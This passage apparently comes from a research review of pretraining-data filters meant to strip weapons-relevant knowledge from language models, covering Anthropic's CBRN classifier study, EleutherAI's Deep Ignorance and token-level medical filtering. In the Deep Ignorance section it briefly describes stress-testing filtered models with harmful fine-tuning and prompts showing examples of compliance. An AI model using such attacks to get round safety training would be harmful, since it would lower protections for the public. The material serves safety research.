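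Heineman and colleagues compared this noise with the signal, meaning how widely scores are spread across models trained on different datasets. A test with a spread of ten points and noise of 0.5 has a signal-to-noise ratio of 20, while a steadier test with a spread of two points and noise of 0.2 has a ratio of 10. The ratio correlated at 0.79 with decision accuracy on DataDecide's models, while neither the spread nor the noise alone predicted that accuracy well. Averaging the scores of several saved copies of a model reduces the noise, and they found that it also improves the predictions.

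Running more seeds won't fix a reversal caused by poor settings, because every run uses the same settings. To test for this, researchers can try several learning rates for each dataset. In experiments with a billion-parameter model, Wang and colleagues mixed low-perplexity and high-perplexity web pages in different proportions. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻³, a mixture with 30% high-perplexity pages looked best. After tuning, its loss was more than 0.05 higher than that of a mixture with 50%. Batch size and weight decay mattered much less when the learning rate was small.

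Repetition reverses rankings when a strict filter leaves too little text for the large run. If a filter keeps 300 billion tokens, a proxy trained on 28 billion repeats no text unless the corpus contains copies, but a model trained on three trillion must go through the whole set ten times. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) demonstrates this effect using image-caption pairs. In the shortest runs, keeping the best 10–20% of pairs worked best and keeping 40% worked worst. In longer runs, up to twenty times the length, the strict selections lost their advantage because the models kept training on the same pairs. Mohri and colleagues found the equivalent effect in text, where unfiltered data eventually overtook DCLM's filtered versions.

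One remedy is to shrink the filtered dataset along with the training run. In the example above, the proxy would train ten times on the same 2.8 billion tokens. This is hard to do well because random sampling also breaks up groups of duplicate documents, as Penedo and colleagues showed. Losing those duplicates may matter, since *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) reports evidence that documents with many copies in DCLM-Baseline tend to be of higher quality. Wang and colleagues avoided repetition in all their runs and leave the design of proxies for repeated data to future work. A hazard filter that removes a few per cent of the corpus is unlikely to cause a data shortage, but one applied after a strict quality filter might make an existing shortage worse.

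The remaining cause is a real difference in what models of different sizes learn. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and tested whether models could complete each person's birth date, birthplace, university, field of study and employer. With the share of biographies held constant, small models remembered almost none of them, but above a certain model size, accuracy rose quickly to more than 60%.

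The share of biographies had a similar threshold. Models with 410 million parameters memorized almost none of the facts when biographies made up 30% of the training text, but about 80% of them at 40%. Longer training barely helped below the threshold. A 70-million-parameter model scored close to zero after training on 512 billion tokens, a fifth of them from biographies, even though each biography appeared about 3,000 times.

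Gu, Lyu and colleagues explain this by limited capacity. A small model reduces its overall loss most by storing common patterns in web text. A larger model has already captured the most valuable of these, so storing the biographies becomes worthwhile. The best mixture for a small model can therefore be wrong for a large one, even with perfect tuning and no noise, and only training at more than one size can reveal this.

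### Rare and specialised subjects

The agreement found in these studies mostly concerns broad quality, such as average scores on ten tests or loss on general text. A rare subject barely affects such averages. If one token in 10,000 belongs to a dangerous subject, and filtering raises a model's loss on those tokens by 1, a large change, then its average loss over text with the same mix of subjects rises by only 0.0001. The filtered and unfiltered datasets would look nearly identical by this measure, and a proxy's success at ranking hundreds of pairs that differ more doesn't show that it could rank this one.

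None of the three studies includes a dataset with a rare subject carefully removed. Wang and colleagues came closest by making versions of the Pile without medical papers or code, but those are large sources, and the researchers ranked the datasets mainly by loss over the whole Pile. Ranking datasets correctly is also not enough for a hazard filter, because its designers need to know how far the score will fall. Predicting a fall of one point counts the same toward decision accuracy as predicting a fall of twenty.

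Testing the subject directly avoids the averaging problem, but a small proxy model may fall below the threshold and learn almost nothing about the subject with or without the filter. Small models often score at chance on specialist tests. Khaddaj and colleagues found that loss was sometimes still useful when accuracy was at chance, but Gu, Lyu and colleagues found thresholds in loss as well as accuracy.

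The more dangerous error occurs when the proxy can learn the subject from the unfiltered data but not from what the filter misses. If a filter removes 90% of the relevant documents, the proxy's score may drop to chance, suggesting complete success, while a larger model that can learn from rarer material learns most of the subject from the remaining 10%. The experiments with biographies don't show how likely this is for real hazards, because the biographical facts were random and made up a far larger share of the text, while knowledge about weapons is rarer and overlaps with ordinary science. They do show that a hazard filter needs testing at several model sizes, including sizes at which a model trained on the unfiltered data clearly knows the subject.

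## Anthropic's weapons-data filter: classifier accuracy against training results

In August 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published a test of a filter meant to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons from pretraining data. They measured both the filter's accuracy on labelled documents and the hazard scores of models trained on the data it kept. They preferred filtering to unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model, because unlearning often leaves the knowledge recoverable or damages other abilities. One filter lowered the hazard score, but accuracy on labelled documents was a poor guide to which filter would do so. When they added their most accurate classifier as a second stage, the hazard score rose slightly.

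### The classifiers

Chen and colleagues describe six classification methods, which belong to five types:

| Type | How it scores a document | Model it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted constitutional | A large model compares the document with written rules about CBRN content | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Fine-tuned constitutional | A small model applies what it learned from labelled harmful and harmless examples | One much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku |
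| Holdout loss | A model specialised in CBRN text and an ordinary model both predict the document, and the filter compares their losses | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| fastText | A lightweight word-based classifier, like DCLM's, scores the text | None |
| Named entities | A program counts how densely the document uses names from a list of CBRN terms | None |

The "constitution" in constitutional classifiers is a set of written rules. Anthropic also uses these classifiers to screen conversations with its released models. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic sorts uses of a model into prohibited, permissible but relevant to weapons, and clearly permissible. It then generates synthetic prompts and responses of each kind and fine-tunes language models on them. Chen and colleagues cite the same line of research for their fine-tuned classifier, so it may also have learned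 from synthetic examples.

The holdout-loss method flags a document if the specialised model predicts it much better than the ordinary model does. Suppose the ordinary model has a loss of 2.6 on each of two pages, while the specialised model has a loss of 2.0 on the first and 2.5 on the second. The first page is more likely to concern weapons because the specialised model's loss is lower by 0.6 on that page and by only 0.1 on the second.

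### Test documents written by a model

Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they used language models to write some. For the harmless set, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered chemistry and biology questions from MMLU. For the harmful set, a "helpful-only" version of the same model, which doesn't refuse dangerous requests, answered questions from WMDP. They measured F1 on these documents for every classifier except the named-entities method, which they had designed to catch only some kinds of harmful text.

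The prompted classifier had the highest F1 score, 0.96, and the fine-tuned one was second with 0.94. On a test set with 500 documents of each kind, these scores would mean 40 and 60 mistakes if each classifier made as many false alarms as misses. Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over a whole pretraining corpus would have taken too much compute, so Chen and colleagues filtered the corpus with the small fine-tuned model.

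These documents are an easy test. Both sets are exam answers written by two versions of one model, so a classifier mainly has to recognise the subject. A real corpus also contains histories of chemical warfare, patents and safety data sheets. The prompted classifier may also have had an advantage because it ran on the same model that wrote the harmless documents.

Chen and colleagues also read samples of the real documents that their filter flagged and found that these matched the content they wanted to remove. This checks precision, though they give no figure for it. It does not measure recall, because the samples exclude any hazardous documents that the filter missed.

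### Paired training runs

For the training test, Chen and colleagues trained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and one on the same number of filtered examples drawn from a larger pool. For instance, if the run needs a million examples and the filter removes 2%, the pool must contain about 1,020,400. The filtered model then trains on about 20,000 examples that the unfiltered model never saw, so any difference in scores reflects both the removed examples and their replacements.

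The hazard benchmark was WMDP. The retain benchmarks were the chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, which the post calls Natural Science, together with MMLU as a whole, mathematics, prose and code. For the multiple-choice tests the researchers used the chance-corrected score relative to the unfiltered model. For prose and code they used perplexity:

score = 2 − (perplexity with filtering / perplexity without filtering)

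A score of 1 again means no change, but the scale is different. If perplexity rises from 10 to 10.5, the score is 0.95. FineWeb-Edu raised perplexity on general web pages from 12.7 to 15.6, and even that large shift would score 0.77. A prose score close to 1 is therefore weak evidence that a filter has done no harm on a narrow subject. Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive filter did most of its harm on the Natural Science questions.

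### Why the most accurate classifier did not help

Chen and colleagues compared three filters by training models on the data each one kept. The first used only the fine-tuned classifier. The second used the classifier and the named-entities list in parallel to flag documents. The third was a two-step filter that added the prompted classifier. For each filter, they tried several thresholds and plotted the hazard score against the Natural Science score.

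Adding the named-entities list did not consistently improve results, perhaps because the fine-tuned classifier already caught most documents containing those names. The two-step filter did worse than either of the others, raising the hazard score slightly.

This is more surprising because the labelled documents were answers to questions from WMDP and MMLU, which the researchers later used to test the trained models. That overlap should have made F1 a better predictor of training results here than elsewhere.

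Chen and colleagues suggest that real pretraining documents differ from the synthetic ones in the classifier test. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reports a similar problem with a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons, since real conversations often fall into grey areas that synthetic data captures poorly. But a difference between real and synthetic text could weaken both the prompted and the fine-tuned classifier, and the fine-tuned one still worked. Chen and colleagues therefore add that harm may be too nuanced to specify in a prompt, while a fine-tuned model can learn it from labelled examples.

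How the two steps combine may also matter. Presumably the small model scans the corpus and the large model reviews only the documents the small model flags, which would save compute. In that case the second step can only return documents to the corpus. Its F1 on the full set of synthetic documents is then the wrong measure, because the harmless documents it reviews are the ones that most resemble hazardous ones. Suppose the first step flags 1,000 documents, of which 300 are hazardous, and the second step wrongly clears 40% of the hazardous ones. That would return 120 hazardous documents to the corpus, an error that a test on clear-cut examples would not have predicted.

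A two-step filter that clears most of what it reviews removes less text, so the filtered and unfiltered corpora would be nearly the same and the relative score would stay close to 1. This could explain why the hazard score didn't fall, but not why it rose.

Chance could explain the rise. The post reports an accuracy of 33.7% for the unfiltered model, 8.7 points above guessing, and gives its accuracies with a margin of ±0.4 points. If that margin is the standard error of each model's accuracy and the errors are independent, the difference between two equally capable models has a standard error of √(0.4² + 0.4²), or about 0.57 points, which is 0.065 on the relative scale (0.57/8.7). A filter with no effect would then score above 1 half the time and above 1.065 about one time in six. Scores above 1 at several thresholds would be stronger evidence of a real rise, unless the researchers compared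 them all with a single unfiltered model that happened to score low.

It is also possible that the prompted classifier judged the documents correctly and did worse on the benchmark as a result. A paper on how a virus enters cells might break none of the rules about weapons, so a careful reader would clear it, but it could still help a model answer a WMDP question. If so, the fine-tuned classifier would lower the score more because it removed more of the related science, which might also weaken the model's knowledge of ordinary biology.

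The published results can't distinguish between these explanations. A filter that removes too little, together with a small rise due to chance, would be enough to explain the results even if the prompted classifier has no special weakness. To test the explanations, researchers could label a sample of the real documents on which the two classifiers disagree. They could also set the thresholds so that each filter removes the same number of documents, then train several models on each filtered dataset.

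DCLM reported a similar mismatch. AskLLM's judgements agreed best with human readers, but a model trained on the pages it selected was worse than one trained on fastText's selection. Chen and colleagues did not report training a model on data filtered with their own fastText classifier. It had a lower F1 than the two leading classifiers, but given their results, that is little reason to rule it out.

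### The size of the reduction

After these comparisons, Chen and colleagues chose the fine-tuned classifier alone. At a threshold of 0.939, filtering reduced accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, the relative score is

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 = 0.67

The filtered model therefore kept two-thirds of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, which is the 33% reduction reported in the post. Raw accuracy fell by 2.9 points, or 29 questions in every 1,000.

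If a model either knows an answer or guesses at random among four options, the share of answers it knows is roughly its accuracy in percentage points above chance, divided by 75. By this estimate, the model trained without the filter knew 11.6% of the answers and the one trained with it knew 7.7%. Real models also eliminate some options and make systematic mistakes, so these shares are only illustrative, but they show that even the unfiltered model knew few of the answers.

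The post does not give an uncertainty for the 33%, but the published accuracies allow an estimate. If ±0.4 is an independent standard error for each model, the standard error of the ratio is approximately

0.67 × √[(0.4 / 5.8)² + (0.4 / 8.7)²] = 0.055

The reduction is then 33%, with a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points and a 95% interval of roughly 22% to 44%. The raw drop is about five times its standard error, so on this assumption it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

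The assumption may be wrong, because the post doesn't explain what ±0.4 measures. If it is a 95% interval, the uncertainty is about half as large. ±0.4 also looks too small to be the usual error from a limited number of questions. A standard error of 0.4 points at this accuracy would require about 14,000 questions, and WMDP has only a few thousand. The figure may instead describe variation across repeated evaluations of the same model. Question sampling matters less here than usual, because both models answered the same questions and a hard set would lower both scores.

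Variation between training runs matters more. In DataDecide, the standard deviation between runs was as high as two points for some datasets. If it were one point here, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of 1.4 points, and a drop of 2.9 points would be about twice that. Training several pairs of models with different seeds at the chosen threshold would show whether the drop exceeds this variation.

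### A threshold chosen from the reported results

Chen and colleagues present the threshold as something developers can adjust, with stricter filtering increasing safety but removing more useful ability. They chose 0.939 after seeing results for several thresholds, then reported its result from the same experiments. This tends to exaggerate the benefit, because a threshold can look best partly through luck.

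If five thresholds all truly reduced the hazard score by 28%, and each measurement had an independent error of 5.5 points, the largest of the five measured reductions would average about 34%. The actual bias from choosing the best result is probably smaller, because neighbouring thresholds keep mostly the same documents and may be compared with the same unfiltered model. Choosing a threshold this way could also bias the retain benchmark results, since the researchers looked for one with no significant harm on any of those benchmarks. It would be cleaner to set the threshold first, then train a new pair of models and report only their scores.

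The score of 0.939 is also hard to interpret outside this study, because it comes from one classifier and the post does not give the share of the corpus that scored above it. Without that share, other developers can't compare this filter with a stricter one or tell how much text they would need to replace.

Chen and colleagues found no significant drop on any retain benchmark at the chosen threshold. But in mathematics, filtering lowered the score at some thresholds and raised it at others. There is no obvious reason why removing text about weapons would improve a model's mathematics, so these changes are probably mostly noise, as Chen and colleagues also suggest. With this much noise, a moderate drop could fail to reach significance.

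The same problem could affect Natural Science. The post gives raw accuracies only for the hazard benchmark, so the following numbers are invented. If the unfiltered model scored 40%, which is 15 points above chance, and each accuracy had a standard error of 1.5 points, the relative score would have a standard error of about 0.14. The filter could then remove a tenth of the model's above-chance score in biology and chemistry, and the test would usually not detect the loss. Reporting the estimated drop with its confidence interval would be more informative than saying the drop wasn't significant.

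### An undisclosed model size

Chen and colleagues describe the model only as "medium" in size, without giving the number of parameters or training tokens, so readers can't tell how its scale compares with that of Anthropic's released models. Earlier evidence is mixed on whether filtering becomes more or less effective as models grow. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports that it is more effective for larger models, but that result comes from removing medical tokens and measuring loss. Gu, Lyu and colleagues' experiments with invented biographies suggest instead that missed documents matter more in larger models.

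Because the starting score was low, the 33% reduction also doesn't imply a 33% reduction in a model that answers most of the questions correctly. A model only 8.7 points above guessing has probably learned the easier or more widely repeated facts on the test. Those facts may be harder to filter out, because they appear in so many ordinary documents, or easier, because the relevant pages name the subject plainly.

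WMDP is also an imperfect measure of the threat that concerns Anthropic. In its safety-level report, Anthropic says that most of the risk comes from helping someone through long processes over repeated interactions. Its protections for released models are not meant to block single, commonly available facts. WMDP consists of separate multiple-choice questions, so it measures something closer to knowledge of such facts.

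Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, in ways closer to the threat. Its *System Card* (2025) describes a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants with only basic internet resources averaged 25%, while those who could also use Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed averaged 63%. Testing a filter this way would require a filtered model strong enough to help people, which a medium-sized proxy may not be.

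### Use in released models

Anthropic's public documents don't show whether it has used this filter in a released model. The system card for Claude Opus 4 mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods", including classification, but not what they remove. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, describes filtering and blocking to remove illegal content but doesn't mention weapons knowledge. Neither document is detailed enough for these omissions to count as evidence that Anthropic doesn't filter such text.

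Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, later gave a more negative account on X. He wrote that the company had looked into filtering for chemical and biological weapons and decided it was not the right fit. He said that removing only directly relevant text had relatively small effects, and he expected that a larger effect would require removing a very broad range of biology and chemistry. He also expected filtering to matter less as models do more of their own research with tools. Wei gave no scores, so it isn't clear whether he was describing new experiments. His account may not contradict the post's figures, since a drop of 2.9 points could be described as both a 33% reduction above chance and a "relatively small" effect.

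OpenAI has been more explicit about using such a filter. According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had filtered harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", from the pretraining data for its open-weights model, whose parameters anyone can download. In the same article, Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, complained that AI companies reveal very little about how they pretrain their models.

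The case for filtering is stronger for an open-weights model, because the developer can't screen conversations once people run the model on their own computers. But those people can also fine-tune it, and Chen and colleagues left it to future work to test whether a filtered model can relearn what was removed. They point to a concurrent study, Deep Ignorance, which tested filtered models by fine-tuning them on harmful text. O'Brien, who led that study, writes in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that the Anthropic results are similar to its results.

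## Deep Ignorance: 6.9-billion-parameter models trained without dual-use biology

Chen and colleagues did not disclose the size of their model or the share of text their filter removed. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study from about the same time, reports both, and its researchers released the trained models. They filtered out text about dual-use biology, meaning biology that could help either medicine or a weapons programme, and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. Most of the team worked at EleutherAI or at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that researches risks from advanced AI.

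Deep Ignorance measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, the biology questions in WMDP. With cloze scoring, which doesn't show the model the answer options, the model trained on the most strictly filtered data scored at the level of guessing. When it could see the options, it kept more than half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing.

### A blocklist and a classifier

The WMDP release includes 24,453 papers on the hazardous subjects, including those used to write the test questions, and 66,360 papers on general biology. O'Brien and colleagues used these papers to build a two-stage filter.

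For the blocklist, Llama 3.3 70B extracted technical terms from 15,231 of the hazard papers, then classified each term by whether it was, on its own, relevant to biological risk. The researchers kept a term only if the hazard papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences in the two sets of papers. The final list has 6,178 terms. Some name groups of viruses, but others, such as "bioinformatics" and "memory B cells", are common in ordinary biology. The filter flags any document that contains at least two of the terms, which requires only text matching on ordinary processors.

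A classifier can then review the flagged documents. It is ModernBERT-Large, a small language model, fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents. Nearly all the expert labels were for scientific papers, but hazardous knowledge could also appear in other kinds of text. The team therefore had Llama 3.3 70B label about 75,000 web pages flagged by the blocklist, and had a smaller Llama model rewrite papers as news articles, lectures or exams.

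The classifier scores long documents in pieces and removes a document if any piece exceeds the threshold. It could therefore catch a passage deep inside a manual, which FineWeb-Edu's classifier would miss because it reads only the opening. The team set the threshold at 0.0105, equivalent to a probability of about 1%, because they preferred removing harmless text to missing hazardous text.

### What the blocklist's recall measures

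O'Brien and colleagues tested the blocklist on two sets of documents. On WMDP's papers and the rewritten versions, recall was 98.0% and precision was 58.3%. When they added web pages labelled by Llama, recall was 98.2% and precision fell to 44.0%.

The added pages could not have revealed any misses, because the blocklist had already flagged all of them. Consistent with this, the published counts show that adding the pages raises false alarms by about 6,600, almost exactly the number of added pages that Llama judged harmless. The 98% recall therefore applies to papers like those that supplied the terms, and does not measure how many web pages the blocklist misses because they describe the same biology in plainer words.

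The same labels do give a rough estimate of precision on the web. Llama classified 8,538 of the 74,865 flagged pages (11%) as containing the targeted knowledge. If those pages are typical, about 89% of the web pages that the blocklist flags are false alarms. The true share of false alarms could be higher, because Llama was prompted to count borderline pages as hazardous.

O'Brien and colleagues did not measure either stage's accuracy on the full training data, because labelling enough of it would have been too difficult. They inferred from the trained models' low WMDP-Bio scores that recall was high enough. This is a reasonable use of a training run, but it tests recall only for text that helps a model answer WMDP-Bio questions.

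### How much text each filter removed

The models trained in two phases. Pretraining used 500 billion tokens of web text. Annealing, a shorter final phase that restarts the learning rate and then lowers it, used 50 billion tokens with a larger share of science and instructions. The researchers could apply a different filter in each phase, and they gave names to three of the combinations:

| Filter | Pretraining documents removed | Annealing documents removed |
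|---|---|---|
| Strong: blocklist alone in both phases | 8.42% | 9.36% |
| Weak: blocklist alone in pretraining, blocklist and classifier in annealing | 8.42% | 4.96% |
| Extra-weak: blocklist and classifier in both phases, with the threshold raised to 0.5 | 0.94% | 2.02% |

The weak filter is therefore as strict as the strong one for ten-elevenths of training. In the weak filter's annealing phase, the team replaced the removed documents with others that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared, to keep the amount of science about the same.

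Most documents removed from the annealing data were scientific papers or web pages. A random sample of the weak filter's removals includes a study of hepatitis B patients, a news report on oil prices that mentions the Omicron variant, a Wikipedia page about a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering. The researchers acknowledge that their filters probably have high false-positive rates.

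### A baseline with something to lose

The pretraining text was a deduplicated version of DCLM's dataset, so it had already passed a quality filter. Half of the annealing data was more text from DCLM, 23% was scientific papers, and 17% was FLAN, the collection of instructions that Yu and colleagues used in one of their experiments. O'Brien and colleagues included more science than usual to raise the unfiltered model's score on WMDP-Bio, and used FLAN partly to familiarize all the models with questions and answers.

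Deep Ignorance trained its baseline until it passed 50% on WMDP-Bio, then used the rest of its budget for filtered models. The baseline's final score was 52.8% on the full test, nearly 28 points above guessing. The unfiltered model in Anthropic's experiment was only 8.7 points above guessing on WMDP, so a filter had much less room to lower the score.

Every model had the same architecture and hyperparameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. Filtering left fewer documents, so the filtered models made slightly more than one pass through their data to reach that total. This is far less repetition than under the strict quality filters that Mohri and colleagues tested.

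### The price of a training run

One complete run took about 15,600 H100 hours, or five days on 128 chips. That is roughly twice what a run at DCLM's largest scale takes. The contract for all the study's pretraining runs cost $476,000.

The list of released models implies four pretraining runs, one without a filter and three with different filters, followed by eight annealing runs. Together these used as many tokens as 4.4 complete runs. If the contract covered only these runs, a complete run cost about $109,000. If it also covered unreleased runs, the figure would be lower. Training the baseline and the strong-filter model with two more seeds each would have added four complete runs and up to $440,000, nearly doubling the budget.

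The team released only one model for each combination of filters, so the results don't directly measure how much scores vary between seeds. Repeating just the annealing phase would need about a tenth of the compute, but would miss any variation that arises in pretraining. Other researchers could instead estimate the noise from saved copies, without training anything, because Heineman and colleagues found that variation between such copies correlates closely with variation between seeds. The web page for the baseline model, EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, lists 101 saved copies for each pretraining run and 11 for each annealing run.

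Filtering needed little computation. Building the two-stage filter and applying it in both phases added 0.83% to the arithmetic operations in a training run, about half of it from generating synthetic documents for the classifier. The filtering run took a larger share of chip time, occupying 80 H100s for about a day and a half. That is 2,880 chip-hours, or 18% of the total for a training run, possibly because the chips worked well below full speed or waited for the text matching. Even so, a developer can filter a corpus several times in the chip time it takes to test one filter by training a model.

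### Scores with and without filtering

O'Brien and colleagues report WMDP-Bio results on two subsets. The multiple-choice subset has 868 questions and excludes questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. The cloze subset has 1,076 questions that make sense without the options. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the baseline and every combination of filters. "Both" means the blocklist followed by the classifier.

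| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, cloze | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97 | 36.34 | 44.92 | 76.44 | 47.08 | 55.75 |
| Both, threshold 0.5 (extra-weak) | Both, threshold 0.5 | 38.02 | 29.37 | 44.13 | 77.04 | 46.85 | 55.29 |
| Both | Blocklist | 36.75 | 25.19 | 43.16 | 77.20 | 48.86 | 55.67 |
| Both | Both | 35.25 | 25.74 | 43.91 | 78.35 | 51.81 | 55.41 |
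| Blocklist (weak) | Both | 33.99 | 26.77 | 44.82 | 76.88 | 54.05 | 55.78 |
| Blocklist (strong) | Blocklist | 35.37 | 24.44 | 43.21 | 75.73 | 47.29 | 55.90 |

The strong-filter model's chance-corrected score is 0.58 times the baseline's on multiple choice and −0.05 times the baseline's on cloze. A blog post about the study, EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, says the best filters reduce WMDP-Bio performance to "near-random chance". That is accurate for cloze, but every filtered model scored at least nine points above chance on multiple choice.

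These drops are probably real, even though the training runs were not repeated with different seeds. With the strong filter, accuracy fell by 7.6 points on multiple choice and 11.9 on cloze. If the two models' errors were independent, the limited number of questions would give these differences standard errors of about 2.3 and 2.0 points. All five filtered models, from three separately filtered pretraining runs, also scored below the baseline in both formats. The order of the four stricter filters is much less certain. Their multiple-choice scores are within 2.8 points of one another, and the filter with the best multiple-choice result has the worst cloze result of the four.

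The extra-weak filter removed about a ninth as many pretraining documents as the strong filter, yet it produced 65% of the strong filter's drop on multiple choice and 59% of its drop on cloze. The documents that the classifier rated most hazardous therefore seem to matter most. The rest of the drop required removing much more text, including a lot of ordinary biology. This partly supports Jerry Wei's view that a larger effect would require removing a broad range of science, although the narrow filter's effect here was substantial.

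Most of the difference in cloze scores appeared before annealing. After pretraining alone, the unfiltered model scored 36.1% on cloze and the model trained on blocklist-filtered text scored 25.7%. Annealing then raised the unfiltered model's multiple-choice score from 38.3% to 43.0% but hardly changed its cloze score. The unfiltered model evidently learned what the cloze questions test from the web text, so filtering only the scientific papers in the annealing data would not have prevented it.

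Low scores alone do not show that a model lacks the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered baseline. This form of fine-tuning scrambles a model's internal activations when it processes text on a chosen subject. A version that also trained the model to resist attempts to undo the scrambling scored 27.4% on multiple choice and 24.4% on cloze. It matched the strong filter on cloze and scored lower on multiple choice, even though the model had been trained on all the biology. The researchers are interested in filtering mainly because the two methods differ in how easily fine-tuning restores the scores.

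### General ability and nearby biology

The model trained with the weak filter averaged 57.9% on the four general tests, compared with 56.1% for the baseline. Nearly all of that gain comes from LAMBADA, the last-word test, while scores on PIQA and HellaSwag barely changed. LAMBADA scores were also unstable here, with the unfiltered model scoring 63.0% before annealing and 47.1% afterwards. Another table in the paper lists the finished baseline at 51.9%. The seven-point gain on LAMBADA is therefore poor evidence that removing biology helps a model read.

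The strong filter lowered MMLU by 1.7 points, which EleutherAI calls a slight regression. The two models with blocklist-only annealing data have the lowest MMLU scores in the table, perhaps because the blocklist removed more science from that phase. But noise could be about as large as this effect. Before annealing, the model trained on blocklist-only data scored 43.5%, while the model trained on data filtered with both stages scored 41.0%, even though the blocklist alone filters more heavily. Stricter filtering is unlikely to have caused that 2.5-point improvement.

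A model could lose most of its school biology and still score the same on 53 of MMLU's 57 topics. O'Brien and colleagues therefore test high-school and college biology separately, as harmless knowledge that a developer would want to keep. They leave virology and medical genetics out of this retain benchmark because those topics overlap too much with WMDP-Bio, so a lower virology score could mean that the filter was working as intended.

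Deep Ignorance shows the biology result as a bar in a chart, without giving the accuracy, and describes the filters' effects on general abilities as minor. Its summary of the results claims no apparent net loss in abilities outside biology, which leaves any loss within biology less clear. The test also covers only two topics, so it could miss a moderate loss.

Medicine should also be tested separately. The retain benchmark for subjects outside biology includes MMLU's medical topics, such as anatomy and clinical knowledge, but averages them with law, history and philosophy. The removed documents included papers on hepatitis and Crohn's disease, so a loss in medicine would be unsurprising, and that average could easily hide it. Any real loss in the overall MMLU score probably extends beyond biology. If the 57 topics counted equally, the four biology-related ones would have to fall by about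 24 points each to lower the average by 1.7 points on their own.

EleutherAI concludes from the general scores that filtering too little is a more common concern than filtering too much. The evidence supports this for everyday reasoning and broad knowledge. It is weaker for a hospital or biology department that might use the model, because none of the published scores separately measures the subjects they need.

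### Knowledge and propensities

Filtering has produced less encouraging results when the target was offensive or generally harmful text. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other studies from 2025, one by Maini and colleagues and one by Li and colleagues, who are not the DCLM team. Both groups trained models with fewer than two billion parameters on data that excluded certain kinds of toxic or harmful text, then gave them safety training. These models were sometimes easier to manipulate with adversarial prompts than models whose training data included the harmful text. Both groups suggested that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it.

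O'Brien and colleagues tested this further on two of Maini and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter models. They used several attacks to make the models comply with harmful requests, including fine-tuning them on 3,900 harmful responses and giving them prompts that contained examples of compliance. GPT-4o graded the models' answers to 250 new requests on compliance, correctness and specificity. On average, the filtered models resisted fine-tuning only slightly better than the unfiltered ones and were much more vulnerable to the prompts with examples. Circuit breaking did protect these models.

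The researchers explain the contrast with biology by distinguishing knowledge from propensities. A propensity is a tendency to respond in a certain way, such as insulting people or complying with harmful requests. It needs little precise information, and a model can assemble an insult from words it learned in ordinary text. Knowledge of a particular laboratory technique consists of precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, so a filter is more likely to remove every source. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier work by Lee and colleagues (2025), which also found that filtering could suppress a capability in models with up to 500 million parameters.

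The distinction is plausible, but O'Brien and colleagues present it as speculation, and the experiments do not isolate it. The biology and toxicity models differ in size, training data, filters and safety training as well as in what the filters removed. A fairer test would use the same architecture, training recipe and safety training for all the models, and remove biology from one dataset and toxic text from another.

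Such a test could also show whether a model that knows little about dangerous biology would later be worse at recognising requests it should refuse. The study does not show this because its models had no instruction tuning or refusal training. It is also unclear whether filtering can keep a model from learning a skill. A model might learn to find security flaws from ordinary programming text, even if a filter removed every document about hacking.

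### One size, one subject

The main experiments used one model size and English text, and tested one hazardous subject with short questions. In the conference version of *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) call this narrow setting the study's main limitation. These experiments can't show how the effect changes with scale, or whether filtering text would be enough for a system that also learns from diagrams or videos.

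The models were also weak for their size, because the team trained them on comparatively little text and barely tuned the settings. In the paper's comparison with other models, the baseline scored 43.2% on the multiple-choice subset, OLMo 2 7B scored 58.3%, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 64.6%. On cloze, they scored 36.3%, 42.9% and 46.3%, respectively. The same filter might leave more knowledge in a stronger model.

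Even if the filter's recall stays the same, more relevant text gets through when the corpus is larger. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the size of FineWeb, is 27 times as large as the training data in this study. Suppose relevant documents are equally common in both and the filter misses 2% of them. One pass of training on the larger filtered corpus would then include about 55% as much relevant text as the unfiltered baseline was trained on here.

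## Token filtering of medical text: measuring loss across model sizes

Deep Ignorance tested its filters at one model size. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi, of Anthropic and Stanford, and Alec Radford, an independent researcher, trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters to see how a filter's effect changes with model size. They removed medicine and tried to keep biology, because they could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous capabilities. They also tried a filter that removes single tokens and leaves the rest of the document in place.

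### The floor problem

Without any filter, Rathi and Radford's smaller models answered medical multiple-choice questions so badly that the tests could not show whether filtering worked, because a filter can't lower a score that is already at chance. This happened although medicine is a common subject on the web. Even the 1.8-billion-parameter models did poorly after training on ordinary FineWeb, so the researchers switched to FineWeb-Edu to give them more biomedical text.

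Loss on held-out medical text reflects even progress that is too small to change a model's answers, so the researchers compared all their models by loss and gave question-and-answer tests only to the largest.

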